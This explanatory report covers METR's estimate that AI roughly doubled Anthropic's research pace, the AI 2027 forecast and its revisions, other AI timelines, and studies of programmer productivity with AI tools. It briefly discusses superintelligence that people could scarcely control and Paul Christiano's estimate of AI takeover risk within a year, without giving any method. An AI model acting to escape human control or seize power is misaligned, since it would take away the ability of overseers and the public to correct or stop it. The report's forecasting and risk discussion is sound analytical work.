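OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra using its own tests and experience of the model. On 5 November 2026, twelve days before GPT-6.2 Astra launched, METR published an outside estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the speedup was due to AI.

### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

METR worked on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. According to METR's account of the data, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic shared benchmark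 scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, the history of its algorithmic improvements, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. It withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR therefore relied largely on figures that Anthropic had collected. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the project.

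In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster.

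METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say which of them rested on missing evidence. It admits that readers must trust its judgement far more than they should have to on a question this important. Even with the full data, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit the evidence together.

The team had thought a large acceleration unlikely because they expected diminishing returns to slow progress. Most people who worked on the project now believe it has happened, though they still disagree among themselves. Their change of mind is evidence that the hidden data supported acceleration, but nobody outside the two organisations can check how strongly.

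### How METR arrived at a doubling

METR concludes that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, whose success people can check easily and clearly.

Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

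The figure is a ratio of two slopes. If scores rose by 15 points a year before October 2025 and by 30 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 2, and the company would have made as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate. The real numbers seem close to these. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post that redraws METR's chart, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before.

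Anthropic had already published lower estimates in its models' system cards. The card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an acceleration of at least 1.5 times, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, known as Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October.

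An example with invented scores shows how one new model can have this effect. Suppose that scores rose by 15 points a year until October 2025, and that the models the company released three, six and nine months later fit a line rising by 25 points a year. The ratio of the new rate to the old one is 1.7. An unreleased model finished after twelve months would be 25 points above the starting level if it fit the same line, but it is 31 points above. The best-fitting line from the same starting level now rises by about 28 points a year, and the ratio becomes 1.9. The latest model has the most influence on the slope, so the next one could also move the estimate noticeably in either direction.

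A straight line may not be the best fit for the data. dprkay finds that a jump at Claude Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. The jump might come from a single change, such as training a much larger model, which Anthropic couldn't expect to repeat every year. On this reading, Anthropic has still accelerated, but by less than METR's headline figure. The unreleased models rule out a single jump with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace, although thezvi says that anyone who looked only at released models could argue for it.

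Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

An unusually low starting rate would also inflate the ratio. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a reply published on 21 November, argues that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. A company that is behind can adopt methods that others have already shown to work. METR accepts that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If the normal rate was 20 points a year rather than 15, a recent rate of 30 would be 1.5 times the normal rate instead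 of twice it.

Naam also objects that benchmark scores exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He had already argued this from OpenAI's records, and he now finds a similar gap at Google, where models succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks that take people about nine minutes. An estimate based on benchmarks would be 41 times as long. The size of the gap alone doesn't refute METR, because real and benchmark performance could both be improving twice as fast as before. But Naam says the gap is widening, and if so, Anthropic's progress on real work has accelerated less than its scores have. METR points to some evidence that AECI has instead at times understated how much the real-world effects of AI were growing.

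### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so on this estimate AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

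METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from using more computing power for training, which is the usual explanation for better models. Its reason is that Anthropic's training compute was growing no faster than before.

If that is right, better algorithms and data must have contributed much more than the headline suggests. The economists assumed that training compute and algorithms each add about 7 points a year to the Epoch index. Suppose AECI behaves the same way and the total has doubled from 14 to 28 points a year. Training compute still adds 7, so algorithms must now add 21, three times their earlier contribution.

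Ruling out training compute doesn't show that AI caused the rest, because people can invent a method that speeds up progress without AI's help. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

More computing power for experiments is another possible cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more of it, since their additional ideas are of little use until someone tests them. He uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

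software progress = *c* × labour⁰·⁵⁵ × R&D compute⁰·⁴⁵

Here *c* is a constant, and labour includes the work of both people and AI. If AI doubles the amount of labour while R&D compute stays the same, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its R&D compute, progress becomes twice as fast. In this example AI's labour accounts for 46 per cent of the gain, and Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is also below half. He says the result doesn't depend on this formula.

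His argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, so it is weaker evidence than a record of the company's actual spending. The two estimates also measure different things. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was indirectly responsible for the progress made with them. But a company can't get those chips from better software alone, so they don't count towards a self-sustaining acceleration.

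According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much AI contributed.

### Why METR discounts the twelvefold figure

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

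METR considers these answers very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gives two reasons: employees answered with little effort, and a gain for one person isn't an equal gain for the company. An engineer who spends half the day writing code, and now writes it 12 times as fast, finishes the whole day's work only about 1.8 times as fast. The company may gain even less if the finished code has to wait for a free chip.

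In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), METR's own staff estimated smaller gains from AI than any other group did. METR suspects that they had in mind its past findings of a gap between how much AI seems to help and how much it does.

According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an earlier claim of a fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic valued its AI exactly as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood thought a gain that large very unlikely.

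Greenblatt's formula allows a comparison between these claims and METR's result. Twelve times the labour, with no extra R&D compute, would make software progress almost four times as fast, not far above the threefold rise in the contribution of algorithms calculated earlier. To produce the threefold rise through labour alone, AI would have to make the staff about seven times as productive, well beyond the gain that Redwood doubted. A threefold rise in labour would be enough if R&D compute also tripled. Anyone who accepts METR's estimate but distrusts the polls therefore has good reason to think that Tadepalli is at least partly right. These figures depend on the formula and on how the earlier calculation divided progress between training compute and algorithms, both of which are uncertain.

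### What the R&D Automation Index measures

In September 2026, Anthropic published a more direct measure of AI's role, the R&D Automation Index, which sorts the company's AI research work into levels by how much of it Claude does. The share that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

Claude's share of the work doesn't measure its share of the progress. If Claude leads the most routine quarter of the work, people may still produce nearly all the results that make the next model better. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Both statements are compatible with the 26 per cent figure. If METR's conclusion is right, Anthropic has not reached R&D automatability,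 because its systems still need people for the most important work. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work. These ratings might reflect that Claude wrote most of a project's code but leave out that a person supplied the crucial idea in a conversation. People who know the projects could measure these errors by rating a random sample of the work.

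Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from the data that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. Lifland and colleagues, who brought their forecasts forward mainly because of METR's report, also get a date in late 2027 from this method.

Such dates depend on the shape of the curve, which six months of data is too little to establish. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 90 per cent around December 2027. If it follows an S-shaped curve through the same two points, as the spread of a new technology often does, it reaches 90 per cent in about February 2027. The rise could also stall well below 90 per cent if the remaining work needs the judgement that agents lacked when they tried to write NeurIPS papers.

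### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

METR looked for anything that might stop further progress within twelve months. It saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the supply of new algorithmic ideas, computing power for training and experiments, or data. It infers a significant risk that progress will accelerate further. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, so it isn't confident in the finding. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public version.

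Anthropic keeps buying chips, so the absence of a bottleneck there doesn't show what would happen if it stopped. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. That growth pays for a lot of extra staff and computing power, and self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without those additions.

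The economists' model gives a rough idea of how much AI would have to contribute in that case. In the calculation above, algorithms used to add 7 points a year, or one tripling of their efficiency, and now add 21, or three triplings. In the model, research effort has to triple each time efficiency triples to keep up the pace, so it would have to grow 27-fold a year, and AI would have to provide the entire increase.

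At that rate, AI's effect on research would have to double about every two and a half months. The Slack polls showed a doubling within a few months, so if employees' opinions are accurate, Anthropic would be fairly close to the requirement. But the polls measure only labour, and METR gives them little weight. If the true acceleration was only 1.3 times, the required growth would fall to about sixfold a year, but AI would also have contributed much less so far.

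The doubling is probably not self-sustaining. AI has made progress faster for now, but progress would likely slow if the company's outside inputs stopped growing. That could change if each new model adds more to research than the last, and METR warns that it may have underestimated the effect of automating further research tasks.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

METR's result also matters for Anthropic's promise to take stronger precautions once AI can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams. In a May review, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR criticised for its small sample and wording.

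Anthropic's next risk report, in August, said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this judgement than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models were scoring too highly for the tests to measure further improvement.

METR saw the public and private versions of the August report. It said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed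 Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, went further. Based on their report and Anthropic's policy, she said it looked like the company had already crossed the threshold of dramatic acceleration.

The policy gives no number for "dramatic", so METR's estimate can't settle whether Anthropic has reached that point. Anthropic's August report compared the pace of research with what it would have been without AI, and set the threshold at a factor of two. METR's central estimates put the company just below that threshold, because AI accounts for only about 1.7 of the 1.9. Tadepalli's lower figure for AI's share would put it further below. But the uncertainty in METR's estimates easily extends past two, and a company that waited for proof would take its precautions late.

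McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He promised that "in the coming weeks" the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood relative to its policy. On 21 November, Naam still described Anthropic as expecting to reach the doubling soon, and he called withholding the evidence irresponsible.

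## The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

Five days after METR published its estimate, the AI Futures Project brought its forecast of an intelligence explosion forward to 2027. The group had become known in April 2025 for a story in which AI takes over its own development in 2027, but it had since moved its forecast several years later. Its revisions are useful to study because the same people, with much the same theory, revisited the question repeatedly over nineteen months as new evidence came in.

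### From coding to superintelligence in nine months

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, follow OpenBrain, a fictional company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In mid-2025 its agents are impressive but unreliable. In 2027 they pass four milestones, and at each one the company's algorithms improve faster than human staff could manage without AI:

1. In March, a superhuman coder can do any programming task that the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. Algorithms improve 5 times as fast.
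2. In August, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can do the same for the whole of AI research. The speed-up is 25-fold.
3. In November, a superintelligent AI researcher is far better at the work than any human. The speed-up is 250-fold.
4. In December, a superintelligence is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The speed-up is 2,000-fold.

AI 2027 dates each step by estimating how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next, then allowing for the help they would get from AI. If the speed-up grows at a steady rate between milestones, the nine months from March to December contain about a hundred years of ordinary research on algorithms, about seventy of them in the last month. The scenario therefore allows for superintelligence being very hard to reach. Its boldest assumption is that AI can do this much research in a data centre in nine months.

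The superhuman coder speeds up research only fivefold because experiments still take time and chips. To speed it up further, AI also needs research taste, so that it gets more out of each experiment. *AI 2027* attributes about half of recent AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power, so while chips are scarce, a tenfold speed-up in algorithms alone makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

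### The likeliest year and the median

Most of the authors did not expect all this to happen by the end of 2027. Co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for the intelligence explosion was 2027 when the project began in the summer of 2024, and 2028 by publication. The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a one-in-five chance of things going at least that quickly.

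They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year. The most likely year can come before the median. If someone puts 20 per cent on 2027, 15 per cent on 2028, 12 per cent on 2029, 10 per cent on 2030 and the rest on later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2030. Co-author Eli Lifland added in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had given up some plausibility to add detail, since a vaguer story is more likely to come true.

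The first big revision looked larger than it was because many readers missed that 2027 was the likeliest year in the original forecast, not its central date. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the group had moved its forecast for superintelligence from 2027 to 2034, but 2034 was the central date of a new model. Kokotajlo's own forecast had moved from 2028 to "around 2030".

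### Later dates, then earlier ones

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. Its new milestone was the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the Japanese technology editor 一色 gives the model's central dates as May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. He attributes the delay to shortages of power, data centres and chips. The group gave more weight to its new expectation that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

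The evidence available at the time supported that change. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to 75 per cent in July. At the 65 per cent pace, the year-long progression to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that benchmark scores and data-centre construction kept that average high, while uplift, or how much faster people worked with AI, was only 17 per cent of the predicted figure. This shortfall is serious because uplift drives the loop in the scenario. Revenue was at 80 per cent of its predicted level and later exceeded it, but a company can earn a lot from AI that does little for its own research.

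By April 2026 the dates were moving earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had changed similarly. Both relied on METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. They had previously estimated that this horizon doubled every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one, because he was so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

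Small changes to the required time horizon and the doubling rate can move the forecast by years. If a working year is 2,000 hours, an AI model that can do one-hour tasks is about 12.6 doublings from a three-year horizon, which takes five years and nine months at the old rate. A one-year horizon is about 11 doublings away, which takes three years and eight months at Kokotajlo's new rate. His actual dates are earlier because the group's forecasting model allows the doublings to speed up. Almost nine months of the two-year difference come from lowering the requirement, which rested on a judgement about one model.

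The group came to distrust forecasts based on time horizons. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI helps programmers. Their forecast dates moved only slightly earlier, and Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

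### The November update

In the next update, on 10 November, all six authors forecast that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They now defined SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on AI alone than have the world's best human team without AI. thezvi quotes Lifland as saying that his median had been about 2030. Lifland and colleagues also gave chances of between 35 and 65 per cent that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028.

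Their biggest reason was METR's report, from which they calculated that AI had made Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. That is a much larger effect than making staff 1.7 times as productive. In Greenblatt's formula from the previous section, 1.7 times the labour makes software progress only 1.34 times as fast. If software accounts for half of all progress, overall progress then speeds up by 17 per cent.

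In *AI 2027*, the fictional company reaches an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 about five months later than Anthropic apparently did. Anthropic's lead over the scenario is on this one measure, which had been the furthest behind in February. The lead also depends on how the scenario's speed-ups, which are for algorithms alone, are converted into a figure for all progress.

The authors then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

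| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| The productivity gain that staff report keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Claude keeps taking over Anthropic's research at the recent rate | late 2027 |
| The research gain from each ECI point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | some time in 2027 |
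| The AI Futures Model, using only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these six pieces of evidence depend on Anthropic's figures, which reached the authors through METR, the company or its staff, so the six aren't independent. The authors say that staff may exaggerate their own productivity. The date in Davidson's model depends on software progress being able to sustain its own acceleration, which the economists could not establish.

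I doubt the February date most. The forecasters ran their model many times with different assumptions and discarded the runs in which AI's speed-up in November 2026 did not match METR's estimate. But even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by then was under 4 per cent, so the forecast is based on fewer than forty of every thousand runs. If the real speed-up has a cause that the model lacks, such as extra chips for experiments, the remaining runs match it for the wrong reason and are a poor guide to what happens next.

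The filter also treats 1.7 as certain. Someone who thought there was a 4 per cent chance of so large a speed-up would need evidence 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't to reach even odds. If the total speed-up were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's share would be about 1.24, which is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that thezvi says Greenblatt had expected for the year.

Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and said their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They could not firmly explain why their earlier model had failed. Readers also cannot check the most important input. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains that METR's published report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate needs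 far more and better evidence.

OpenAI's records provide a partial check from another company. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's November follow-up to its September report of the same name, estimated that agents' success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. If both rates follow S-shaped curves through those points, they will reach 95 per cent around mid-2028. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

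These figures count against Naam's earlier view that OpenAI's agents weren't becoming more reliable. Naam now argues that the length of the tasks they can complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario requires. The figures are compatible with this argument, and together they suggest that progress is rapid but somewhat too slow to produce a superhuman AI researcher in early 2027.

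### What other forecasters are predicting

Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 that AI's usefulness would rise gradually, was almost as alarmed as the AI Futures group. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (16 November 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He meant AI that is much better than humans at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. He put the risk of an AI takeover within the year closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent. Mother Jones notes that even people who worry about such a takeover mostly expect it to be years away.

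Christiano's main analogy is with mathematics. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI had produced more advances in mathematics in October than the field had made in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning advanced as quickly. He granted that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power, which is a large concession. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) also says that he has no quantitative model behind his estimates of takeover risk and that any number is a subjective opinion.

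More than twenty researchers, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, took a more cautious position in September. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they use "intelligence explosion" in its everyday sense of years of progress in months, and cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They think one developer could then run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. But *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that they call an explosion far from certain and say that limited computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs might prevent it.

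Broader groups of forecasters give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median of 2050 from its expert panel. In July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus forecast the first general AI system for October 2032. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047.

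| Forecast | What has to happen | Date or chance | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company prefers AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI is much better than humans at almost everything | About one in three within a year | Developers don't slow down |
| Hinton, Bengio and others, September 2026 | AI can do AI research projects that take months | Mid-2028, tentatively | Trends continue |
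| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes several tests, including a long conversation test and assembling a model car | October 2032 | None |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

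The conditions attached to these forecasts matter as much as the dates. The institute's panel gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, so a median of 2050 conditional on that arrival means only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. A deliberate slowdown is also no longer hypothetical, since OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September.

### Milestones and bottlenecks

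The choice of milestone can greatly change a forecast. In AI Impacts' survey, the date for an even chance that machines could do every *task* was 2047, but the date for every *occupation* was 2116. The two milestones describe nearly the same ability, yet the dates are 69 years apart, three times the 23-year gap between the AI Futures group's 2027 and the institute's 2050.

In the same survey, just over half of those who answered a question about an intelligence explosion gave the argument for it at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct. The argument was that a feedback loop, in which AI does nearly all research, would make technical progress more than ten times faster within five years. Many researchers who expect human-level AI to arrive late therefore accept that such a loop could follow it. They disagree with the AI Futures group mostly about when AI will be able to do the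 research.

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil how likely it was that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at over 50. Both thought this difference, a factor of about two and a half, was too small to change how seriously people should take the risk. The gap looks much wider when Kokotajlo's expectation of superintelligence in 2027 is compared with Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation, but those dates refer to different milestones.

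The remaining disagreement is largely about bottlenecks, and it also explains why the milestone matters so much. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives only four months after the superhuman AI researcher. For anyone who accepts that, it hardly matters which of the two a forecast is about. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people who forecast later dates usually reject this step. They think AI would still need data from fields outside AI research, which takes time to collect however clever the AI is. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds. One can therefore consistently expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and an AI that can do every profession in 2050, though few people hold both views.

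### How far to trust the dates

In 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an intelligence explosion was 2027. He moved it to 2028 in April 2025 and to around 2030 that December, but by November 2026 he again expected it in 2027. A forecaster can reasonably change his mind, but one whose median moves by about three years within a year can't know the date to within a few months, so the November dates should be treated as rough estimates.

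Other forecasters changed direction at about the same times. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) called AGI before 2029 substantially less likely, after models failed to jump to eight-hour tasks, as had seemed possible. Most of these forecasters read the same few charts, so their agreement in November 2026 is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

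Forecasts with later dates also have a poor record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a better estimate for anything they promised in six months was six to eighteen months. In 2020 Cotra estimated the date of AGI from the computing power it might need. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing the AI boom, but her central date was in the 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040.

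These errors concern how fast AI improves at things people can measure. No forecaster has a track record of predicting the step from automated AI research to superintelligence, because nobody has yet seen it happen or fail to happen. The nearer milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, will be easier to judge. The filtered model gives a 50% chance of reaching it by February 2027, and most of the group's other methods predict it before the end of that year.

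## Researchers and programmers who work with AI tools

Some forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, at which point companies could do without human researchers. For now, people do the research with help from AI tools. Software that helps people think is the most mature form of intelligence augmentation, and the idea is nearly as old as the field of AI.

### Early plans for thinking with computers

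Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed a partnership in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the routine work in between. When Licklider, a psychologist, tracked his own working hours in 1957, he found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting the results of six speech experiments to a common measure of noise, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He also admitted that he often chose problems because the clerical work was manageable, so a computer might have changed what he worked on as well as how fast he worked.

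In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963), the engineer later known for inventing the computer mouse, defined his aim as increasing a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. His 1962 research plan recommended starting with computer programmers, partly because it's easy to check whether a program works. The more important reason was that his own laboratory would be writing programs, so any tool that made programmers more effective would help the laboratory build the next tool. This is a self-improvement loop that includes people, and Engelbart called its feedback "regenerative".

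Engelbart imagined that three people with such tools might be ten times as effective as three without them, but he wanted experiments to measure any gain. Researchers have now run some, and the gain has been harder to measure in programmers than he hoped.

### Trials with experienced programmers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 developers 246 tasks in mature projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

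The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is not evidence of how current tools perform. Still, what people believed differed from the measured result by almost 40 percentage points, which is a good reason to distrust self-reports.

METR, which ran that trial, began a second one in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). The ten developers from the first trial needed 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 new ones needed 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect in either group.

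METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably put off others. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The first trial may have had a milder form of this problem. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

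Surveys avoid this problem, but they rely on people's own estimates, which can be too high. In 2026, METR asked technical workers how much AI increased the value of their work. They estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. However, the first trial measured a slowdown among other developers around March 2025. The upward trend may be right even if every figure is too high, but only if people overestimate by about the same factor each year.

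### A company that tried to double its output

Researchers can also measure the gain from records of what people produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are changes that programmers submit for colleagues to check before adding them to the shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

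By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI increased output 1.46-fold.

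Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, and the rest of the gain came gradually as they used it more. They may have learned to use it well, but the models also improved during those months, and people who were already becoming more productive may have used AI more. Two stricter methods gave average gains from adopting AI of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant. He et al. think these methods miss much of an effect that grows with use.

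A target for the number of pull requests also gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The developers don't seem to have done so, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The gain was 44 per cent in projects started since 2022 but only 12 per cent in older ones, which fits the slowdown that Becker and colleagues found in mature projects.

The extra code about doubled each reviewer's load, because the company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 per cent. AI took on more of the reviewing, and the share it covered rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes afterwards, so quality probably didn't collapse, but this measure would miss faults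 that take months to appear.

The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so most other companies would probably gain less. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its spending on the main AI tool rose about twentyfold per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

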